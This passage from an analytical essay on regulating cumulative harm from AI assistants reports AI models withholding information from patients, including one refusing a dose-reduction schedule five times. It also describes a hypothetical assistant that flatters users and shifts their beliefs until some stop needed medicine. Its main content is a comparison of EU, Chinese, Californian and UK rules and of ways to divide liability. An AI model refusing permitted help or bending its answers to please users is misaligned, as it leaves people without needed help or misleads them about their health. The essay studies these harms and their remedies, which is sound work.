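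| China's rules on human-like AI | Providers of emotional companionship | Two hours of continuous use, signs of dependence, or an emergency | Both the pattern and session length |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Three hours of use by a known minor, or talk of suicide | Session length and crises |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services for sharing content or searching | A risk to children who are likely to use the service | Repeated exposure to harmful content |
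| Developers' published rules | The developer | The developer's own decision | The pattern, at least in principle |

### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, this harm includes "harms that may be accumulated over time", and the bans can apply even if the company didn't intend any harm.

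The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) recognize that psychological harm can build up before anyone notices it. One example is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which may lead to suicidal behaviour. Regulators can act before the harm appears if it is reasonably likely.

The guidelines also say that an AI system can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, for instance because manipulation got better ratings in training. A provider could therefore break the law even if its chatbot became sycophantic by accident. But the ban doesn't cover "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions against likely serious harm.

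The invented assistant would probably fall outside the ban if it shifted everyone slightly. Under the guidelines, the effect on behaviour must be substantial and is usually judged by how the system would affect an average member of the group it reaches. Here, the average user's conviction rises by only 0.1 standard deviations. The number of people harmed counts towards whether a harm is significant, but the effect on individuals must also be "material and significant in each case". Giving up a necessary medicine meets that standard. The regulator would still have to show that the assistant had seriously impaired those users' judgment, even though most of them needed only a small shift in conviction to stop.

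The case would be stronger if a typical 5% of users shifted by 2 standard deviations. Under the guidelines, regulators can consider specific individuals when an average would be misleading, as it can be with personalized manipulation. Even then, the ban would apply only if the change in belief affected what people did, so it wouldn't cover someone who became certain of a falsehood but never acted on it.

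Lonely adults get less protection than children. The European Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness isn't a "specific" social or economic situation. A company that exploits an adult's loneliness can therefore break only the ban on manipulation, which requires proof that people couldn't make an informed decision. Regulators don't need that proof for children. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a human-like system that encourages unhealthy attachment and distorts a child's understanding of relationships. They also cover a chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist views.

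Regulators have been able to enforce these bans since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented among national authorities. Amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, centralized supervision for the largest providers. Under the new Article 75, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and those that are part of a very large platform or search engine. A small business that builds a chatbot on another company's model would usually still answer to a national authority. The amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, but they don't weaken the existing bans.

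### What the EU's code of practice tests

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists four risks that they must assess, including cyberattacks, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. It emphasises influence that works over several exchanges without people noticing.

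This definition fits propaganda better than flattery. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can make people more hostile to vaccines. The invented assistant strengthens whatever view each user already holds, so a test of average opinion could miss its effect.

The code also generally requires independent evaluators to test a model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. It says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Four weeks may be enough to find out whether a model can persuade someone in a long conversation, but a test that short would probably miss a drift as slow as the one in the invented example.

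### China's rules on emotional companions

China has written rules specifically about emotional dependence on AI. The draft appeared in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, wrote that it could place significant burdens on makers of chatbots as well as companions. The final rules, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), took effect on 15 July 2026. They are narrower than the draft in some ways and stricter in others:

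| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any that imitate a person and interact emotionally | Only those with continuing emotional interaction |
| Flattery | No specific ban | Ban on excessive flattery that causes dependence and damages relationships |
| Dependence | Assess how dependent users are, and intervene if they are addicted | Remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI |
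| Long sessions | After two hours, prompt the user to pause | Every two hours, remind the user to watch the time |
| Suicide risk | A human takes over the conversation and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | A guardian must agree to emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; under-14s need a guardian's consent for other companions |
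| Fines | None beyond those in other laws | Up to 200,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty |

The ban on excessive flattery comes closer to covering cumulative harm than the other rules discussed here. It concerns how a service treats someone over time, so a regulator wouldn't have to find one reply that was unacceptable on its own. It would apparently have to show that the flattery caused dependence and damaged the user's real relationships, which is difficult for the same reasons that trials are. Providers also must not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of their service. That rule is easier to enforce if a company has written the goal down, but a company can produce the same result by pursuing longer conversations.

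Dropping the general duty to assess dependence protects privacy, since a provider would have had to monitor every user's emotional life. But the provider now has to remind a user only after it discovers signs of dependence, which gives it a reason not to look very hard for them. The rules limit this problem by requiring providers to be able to warn about excessive dependence, though they don't define what counts as excessive.

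In City-Yuwa's translation, the two-hour reminder applies to everyone who uses a service continuously, whether or not they show signs of dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead describes it as a duty towards users who show such signs. Xinhua reported that platforms must "limit excessive use", but for adults the rules generally require reminders, which people can ignore.

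Providers must also send regulators a safety assessment before launching a service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They have to report how long people use the service, how old its users are and how it handles emergencies. They don't specifically have to report whether users have become more isolated, so a regulator could receive a complete assessment and still not know whether the service was doing the kind of damage the rules forbid.

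Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the rules for unclear definitions and for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. The special protections now cover only minors and elderly people, and they want providers to consider users' mental condition too. This would help a middle-aged man who becomes dependent after a breakdown, but it would also require the provider to learn something very private about him.

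The final rules might not cover the invented assistant, because they exclude services for answering factual questions, helping with work or teaching, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. A user could get biased answers about his medicine from an excluded assistant for years. Even if the rules did apply, the maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, would be less than 60 cents for each of the 52,000 people who stopped taking their medicine. Regulators could also shut down the service, which a provider would have more reason to fear.

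### California's companion chatbots and Britain's harmful content

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must maintain and publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break.

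Although the law defines companions by their long-term relationships with users, it doesn't require operators to find out how those relationships affect users. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in danger or that the chatbot had become better at detecting danger. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to prevent companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can encourage compulsive use, but legislators removed that requirement.

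SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A family whose child never got the required reminders could use this provision, but they would have to show that the injury resulted from the missing reminders. Someone who received every reminder and became dependent anyway would have no claim under this law.

Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, writes that the California and New York laws let adults decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China also tries to protect people's relationships with one another. This is broadly right, although the break reminders go a little further than preventing suicide. An advantage of the American approach is that no official has to decide whether a contented user's friendship with a chatbot is bad for him.

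Britain's Online Safety Act addresses repeated exposure more directly, but mainly for children. Ofcom, the regulator, recognizes "cumulative harm" when a child repeatedly encounters harmful content or sees harmful combinations of it. It therefore expects services whose recommendation systems pose this risk to show children less of that content. Services must also consider features, such as autoplay, that affect how much children use the service.

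Ofcom's approach still begins with recognizable kinds of harmful content, such as material that promotes depression or shames people for their bodies. It would cover a chatbot that kept telling a girl she was fat more easily than one that kept agreeing with her about her friends. The Act also wasn't written with private conversations with an AI in mind. Ofcom explained in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that users create and share with others, and chatbots that search several websites. Other chatbots may fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but those duties wouldn't apply to telling people what they want to hear, because that is legal.

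### What developers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for their models that address some of these gaps. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, it is acceptable for people to rely on its model Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, a programmer may be happy never to learn a particular language, but someone who depends on Claude for emotional support may also need help finding support elsewhere. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec told models not to flatter users or encourage them to withdraw from other people.

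The constitution also asks Claude to treat some replies as policies. Because Claude usually can't verify who is asking, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would be best overall. Anthropic points out that copies of the same model make similar choices, so a consistent mistake can compound. This reasoning could help Claude catch a misleading answer about vaccines that does no visible harm to any one parent. It is less useful for an answer that is fine for everyone who reads it once but harmful to someone who reads something similar every night, because without memory Claude can't know that it gave the same kind of reply yesterday.

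Outsiders can use test accounts to check whether a model's replies follow the published rules, but they can't easily check whether users endorse their reliance after a year, or whether the company would delay a profitable update if users didn't. A developer can also rewrite its rules whenever it likes. The main legal pressure comes from consumer protection law, because a company that knowingly encourages dependence after publicly promising not to may be misleading people.

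### Whether reminders and time limits work

Many rules use session length because it is easy to measure, but it is a poor proxy for dependence or belief drift. Someone who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes every evening will spend about 61 hours with it in a year without ever receiving a two-hour reminder. Sessions in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial were no longer than ten minutes, and people still grew sadder about parting from the chatbot.

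No published trial appears to have tested whether the reminders in these laws reduce dependence on chatbots. The nearest evidence comes from other products, and it is mixed. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found that letting people set their own daily limits reduced their use of apps such as Facebook by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. In TikTok's internal tests of a prompt shown to teenagers after 60 minutes of use, which became public through a lawsuit by Kentucky, average use fell only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day.

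Compulsory limits can fail too. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) studied billions of hours of video game play in China before and after a 2019 rule limiting minors' daily playing time. They found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. Because their data covered players of all ages, they could have missed a reduction among children, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a limit works just because it is law.

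Even an effective time limit might do little to reduce the harm from biased answers. Suppose the invented assistant's effect on conviction is proportional to how much people use it. If a limit reduced everyone's use by 16%, the average rise in conviction would fall from 0.1 to 0.084 standard deviations, and about 42,000 of the 52,000 extra people would still stop taking their medicine. A reduction as small as TikTok's would prevent fewer than 1,000 cases. A reminder that the assistant is an AI might not prevent any, since it wouldn't correct the biased answers.

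## Dividing responsibility and choosing a remedy

Reminders and time limits do little about a biased assistant because they don't remove the bias. Someone has to do that, and perhaps compensate the people it harmed, but several parties may have contributed to the harm. Suppose the invented provider licensed its model from a separate developer and then added memory. The developer's training made the model lean towards users' views, and the memory carries that bias from one conversation to the next. The user, the other services he consulted and the regulator may also have had a chance to prevent the harm.

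### What each party could have done

Four facts about a party seem relevant to its share of responsibility: how much control it had over the pattern, how easily it could have detected that pattern, what it knew, and how much it gained.

| Party | Control | Ability to detect | Likely knowledge | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training | Can test the model, but may not see the provider's conversations | Its own test results | Licence fees |
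| Provider | Choice of model, instructions, memory | Holds the conversations and can run trials | Complaints and trial results | Subscriptions or advertising |
| User | What to ask and when to stop | Sees only his own history | Usually very little | Help and enjoyment |
| Other services | Their own answers | See only their own part | Rarely know what the user heard elsewhere | Their own revenue |
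| Regulator | Can order changes if the law allows | Can demand data | What companies report | None |

These considerations often point to different parties. The developer has the most control over the lean, but only the provider can see how conversations develop over a year. A regulator that ignored a worrying report had knowledge and power but made no money from the assistant. An auditor could score every party on all four considerations and add up the scores, but nobody could work out what to do from the total.

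Each consideration is better suited to a different decision. Whoever controls the pattern should change it, whoever can detect it should keep looking for it, and whoever knew about it and did nothing deserves a penalty. When nobody can tell which people were harmed, benefit is a good basis for deciding who pays, since a company that profits from a risk to the public can fairly bear the cost.

Someone dividing responsibility could then take these steps:

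1. State the harm and identify a version of the assistant that would have avoided it.
2. List the parties that could have changed the outcome, and what each could have changed.
3. Estimate each contribution by testing the assistant with that part removed.
4. Excuse a party's past conduct if it couldn't reasonably have known about the harm, but still require it to stop contributing.
5. Assign the duties to repair and monitor, along with any penalties.
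6. Decide whether an injured person can collect everything from one company, which can then recover some of it from the others.

### Measuring each contribution

Suppose tests show that the model alone would raise average conviction by 0.06 standard deviations, which would make about 29,000 people stop taking their medicine. Adding memory raises the increase to 0.1 and the number of people to 52,000. Memory does no harm with an impartial model because there is no lean to carry over. An impartial model would have prevented all 52,000 cases, and switching off memory would have prevented 23,000. These figures add up to 75,000, which is more than the number of cases, so they can't be used as shares of responsibility.

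*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a framework based on the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result. It averages what each part adds over every order in which someone could have added the parts. If the model comes first, it adds 29,000 cases and memory adds 23,000. If memory comes first, it adds none and the model adds 52,000. The shares are

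developer: (29,000 + 52,000) / 2 = 40,500 cases, or 78%

provider: (23,000 + 0) / 2 = 11,500 cases, or 22%.

This calculation measures causation and ignores fault. If the developer had warned the provider about the lean and the provider had released the assistant anyway, 22% would seem far too low for the provider. The formula would also give users a share if we included them, since nobody would have been harmed without asking a question. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes recording each party's responsibility along several dimensions, along with the weight given to each dimension. That would make an assessor's choices easier to challenge, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

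### Recent proposals for dividing liability

Several legal scholars would divide liability according to the choices people made in building and using an AI system. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, follows those choices through five stages: setting the system's objective, training it, deploying it, prompting it, and looking after it once people are using it. Hilbert holds a party more responsible the more specifically it intended the output. For outputs nobody intended, Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose maker chooses the odds but not any particular roll. The comparison fits the invented assistant well, because its lean is a change in the odds, and with 100 million users even rare results are practically certain to occur.

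The stages are less separate than this suggests. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, describe development, deployment and use as processes of cooperation. For example, if the developer uses users' ratings to train the next version, a user who rates an answer is both using the assistant and helping to build its successor.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts draw a causal graph, with points for people, companies and AI systems and arrows showing how they influenced one another. The court labels each arrow heavy, moderate or light, based on the purpose behind the conduct, how foreseeable the harm was and whether safeguards were adequate. The AI can't be liable, so the court uses its arrows only to trace the harm back to people and companies.

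In a graph of the invented case, the developer's arrow would be heavy if the developer had discovered the lean in testing and released the model anyway. An ordinary user's arrow would be light, but heavier if the user had ordered the assistant never to disagree. Drawing the graph would help a court avoid overlooking anyone. However, the labels only record the court's judgments, so a court that had drawn two heavy arrows would still need something like the tests with parts removed to decide how to split the bill.

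Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses the interaction log to find where the AI departed from what the user had authorized. In an example based on the Character.AI lawsuits, an AI companion drifts into encouraging self-harm, which its user never requested, and Yao would hold the developer strictly liable. This method is less helpful for the invented assistant, because courts would have to classify "the specific harmful step" and there isn't one. Yao's rule about missing evidence is more useful. If a company kept no logs, or kept only those that made it look good, a court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case.

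A jury may divide fault differently from any of these scholars. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, and 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked for a new division. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, participants gave a larger share to the victim or the person using the AI, and didn't shift all of the AI's fault to the company deploying it.

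Some of this is arithmetic, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. But even after allowing for that, the victim or user received more fault in 27% of these judgments. That isn't always a mistake, because the researchers designed two of the four cases so that the company didn't contribute to the harm. The cases also involved single events, such as an AI deleting a business's files. Still, jurors who blamed the AI itself for the assistant's lean might assign more of the fault to users.

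Legislators have started to write rules for dividing fault, though not for cumulative harm. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* reports that a new Colorado law divides liability for discriminatory automated decisions between developers and the companies that use their systems, according to relative fault. Developers aren't liable for uses they didn't intend. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that an industry-led taskforce in England concluded in July 2026 that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A developer whose own tests had revealed the lean in its model's answers would have trouble calling the harm unforeseeable.

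The hardest case is advice from services that share no information with one another, like the dieter's three apps. Srinivasan (2026) suggests that when AI agents come from different companies, one option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. If the dieter had asked a general assistant to combine the apps' advice into one plan, the assistant's provider could have checked the whole plan, but no company could have done so if she combined the advice herself.

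### Choosing between the remedies

When several companies cause one injury, the law can make each liable for the whole amount or only for its own share. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich company 1% and a poor company 98%. If each company is fully liable, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich one. If liability is proportionate, the rich company owes only $1,000, and the victim may never get the other $98,000 from the poor one.

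The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes each responsible company liable for the full damage. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, and a company that pays can seek a contribution from the others. An AI provider couldn't reduce the compensation it owes by showing that a rival chatbot had also influenced the user, but a court could reduce it if the user was at fault. The three-year time limit for suing starts when the injured person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, which helps people whose harm builds up slowly.

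A fund can pay people who would lose in court because nobody can prove what caused their particular injury. Hilbert mentions the American vaccine fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund would need to charge companies according to how their assistants behave, because under a flat levy a company with an impartial assistant would pay as much as one whose assistant leans to one side.

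Companies' insurance may not cover these harms. In *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, Henson explains that ordinary business policies typically exclude mental and emotional harm and narrowly define the "occurrence" that triggers payment. A year of slightly biased answers may not count as one.

| Remedy | When it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability for each company | The injured people are known, and the companies' contributions are hard to separate | A minor contributor may have to pay for everyone |
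| Proportionate shares | Tests can separate the contributions, and every company can pay | Injured people lose out if one company is bankrupt |
| Industry fund | The harm is established, but nobody can tell whom it affected | A flat levy gives companies no reason to improve |
| Order to change the design | A safer version is available | It doesn't help people already harmed |
| Duty to monitor and report | The harm is uncertain or could return after an update | It doesn't stop the harm by itself |

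Compensation suits identifiable victims because a court needs to know whom to pay and for what. When harm can be detected only in statistics, an order to change the product's design is more useful because it protects future victims without anyone having to identify them. A fund can help people already affected, though it will also pay some whom the product didn't harm.

### If everyone shifts slightly

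In this version, the investigator's file includes the assistant's answers to testers who asked the same questions while posing as users with opposite views. These answers reveal the lean. The file also includes a year-long trial in which 177 of 95,000 people with the leaning assistant stopped taking their medicine, compared with 128 of 95,000 with the impartial one. Separate tests estimate the effects of the model and the memory, and internal records show what each company knew. The investigator can't list the victims, because there is only a 28% chance that the lean was the reason any particular user of the leaning assistant stopped.

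The main remedy is an order to remove the lean. The developer has to retrain the model, since it controls the training. Until it does, the provider should switch to an impartial model or, if it can't, turn off memory, which would reduce the extra cases from 52,000 to 29,000. The provider also has to monitor the assistant and report the results, and the regulator has to check them. The provider should tell users who asked about the medicine that the assistant's answers may have been biased and that they should speak to a doctor before they stop taking it. For people who have stopped but aren't yet ill, this message may help more than money would.

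A fund could reimburse everyone who stopped for 28% of their losses. If those losses averaged $20,000, the average payment would be $5,600 and the total just over $1 billion, or about $10 per user of the assistant. Fully compensating the 52,000 people harmed by the lean would cost roughly the same, if anyone could identify them. The developer would contribute 78% and the provider 22%, unless one of them had hidden what it knew. But 72% of the money would go to people who would have stopped anyway, and the 52,000 would get back only 28% of what they had lost.

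A reviewer would check whether the order had worked by using test accounts to repeat the paired questions after every update. The reviewer would also check that engineers hadn't overcorrected and produced an assistant that argues with everyone. A new trial with 1,570 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the old shift in conviction if it came back. A national fall in the number of people stopping the medicine would be encouraging, but it could have other causes, such as a reassuring news story.

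### If a susceptible 5% shift a lot

Here the trial shows a much larger difference, with 0.92% of people stopping instead of 0.135%, and the strength of people's conviction varies more. The file also contains chat histories that some participants agreed to share, which show some people quickly changing their minds. About 793,000 of the 922,000 users who stopped were in the susceptible group, and the lean accounts for 99% of their cases.

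Victims can now be identified well enough to compensate them. Suppose assessors who read claimants' histories recognize 90% of the susceptible people and mistakenly accept 10% of the others. If everyone who stopped made a claim, the assessors would accept about 727,000 people, of whom 98% would be susceptible. The share is this high because most of these claimants were affected, whereas a search of all users with the same error rates would produce mostly false alarms. The assessors would also wrongly reject about 79,000 susceptible people, so claimants should be able to appeal.

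The developer and the provider should each be fully liable to these users. At $20,000 per user, compensation would total about $14.5 billion, which might bankrupt the provider, so users need to be able to collect from the developer too. The companies could then divide the cost between themselves after retesting the model and the memory, because the contribution of each may be different in this version. Being susceptible is not a user's fault, but a court might award less to someone who had knowingly told the assistant to agree with everything.

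The developer should still remove the lean for everyone, since nobody can tell on the first day who is susceptible. Until then, the provider could ask consenting users every few months how sure they are about the medicine, and give impartial answers to anyone whose view is changing quickly. A reviewer could then spend a year following about 1,330 people who use the corrected assistant and 1,330 who use the impartial version from the trial. The corrected assistant shouldn't lead more people to stop taking the medicine, or make their convictions vary more, than the impartial version does.

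### When nobody should be held responsible

Now suppose the complaint looks just as alarming. Heavy users are three times as likely as light users to have stopped taking their medicine, and their chat histories are full of the assistant agreeing with them. But in the trial, 131 of 95,000 people with the ordinary assistant stopped, compared with 128 of 95,000 with the impartial one. Average conviction and its spread are nearly the same in both groups. Most likely, people who had already turned against their medicine talked to the assistant about it more.

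A trial of this size could still miss a shift of less than about 0.01 standard deviations, which might cause up to 4,500 cases. But that doesn't show that such a shift exists, and almost no popular product could rule out an effect this small. In this version, nobody should have to pay for cumulative harm, and the regulator should publish the result so that people stop repeating the accusation. A user who received a dangerous answer could still sue over that answer.

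If nobody had run a trial or the provider had deleted its logs, the accusation would be untested, and the regulator could reasonably order an investigation. Deleting the logs might also justify a penalty, but the absence of a trial alone wouldn't justify compensation.

### What the remedies could cost

Companies that fear lawsuits may store and inspect more of their users' conversations. Yao wants them to keep tamper-evident records of prompts and approvals, which would make harm easier to prove but would also store people's secrets. However, testing a policy doesn't require monitoring everyone. A trial of the average shift needs about 3,140 consenting people, or one in 32,000 of the assistant's users. Even the trial of severe cases needs only about one in 500. The main weakness is that the people most at risk may be the least likely to volunteer, so researchers would have to actively recruit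 isolated and ill people. A sample also can't help a user in immediate danger, so the provider would still need a separate system for emergencies.

People may also lose support they value. Some experiments have found that people feel less lonely after talking to an empathetic chatbot, and a provider told to stop flattering users might also make its assistant cold. A design order should target the lean and leave the warmth alone where possible. The provider could test a version that is kind but doesn't change its view of the evidence to please the user. If the provider couldn't separate the two, the regulator would have to weigh the benefits of the warmth against the harm from the lean.

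Another danger is that assistants will refuse to help. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) gave AI models medical questions written once as if by a patient and once as if by a doctor. In one question, a patient had ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Claude Opus warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription, but refused all five times to provide a schedule for reducing the dose. When the question came from a psychiatrist, it provided one every time. All five models that Gringras could compare left out more of the important information when answering patients than when answering doctors. The average difference on a four-point scale was 0.38 points when one AI model graded the answers and 0.22 when another did.

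Gringras wrote the questions to make caution conflict with helpfulness, so these results don't measure how often models withhold help in ordinary use. The doctors' versions also differed in wording and clinical detail. Refusing wasn't obviously wrong in the alprazolam case, because ten days is too short to come off such a dose safely. But the study illustrates how a company could reduce the number of harmful answers and leave some patients worse off.

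In *Defensive AI*, Gringras argues that withholding information can create liability too. An American court held a city liable when a crossing guard failed to turn up, because parents had come to rely on the guard. Similarly, a company that encourages people to ask about their health may owe them a careful answer. Such a duty would discourage some defensive refusals, though a court might treat an openly stated refusal differently from false reassurance.

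A regulator can also guard against refusals by judging the remedy on its results. Suppose impartial answers persuade 60,000 worried users who would have stopped taking the medicine without an answer to stay on it. A provider that refused all questions about the medicine would then do more harm than the lean did. The provider could test this by adding a refusing version to the trial and comparing how many people stop taking their medicine with each version.
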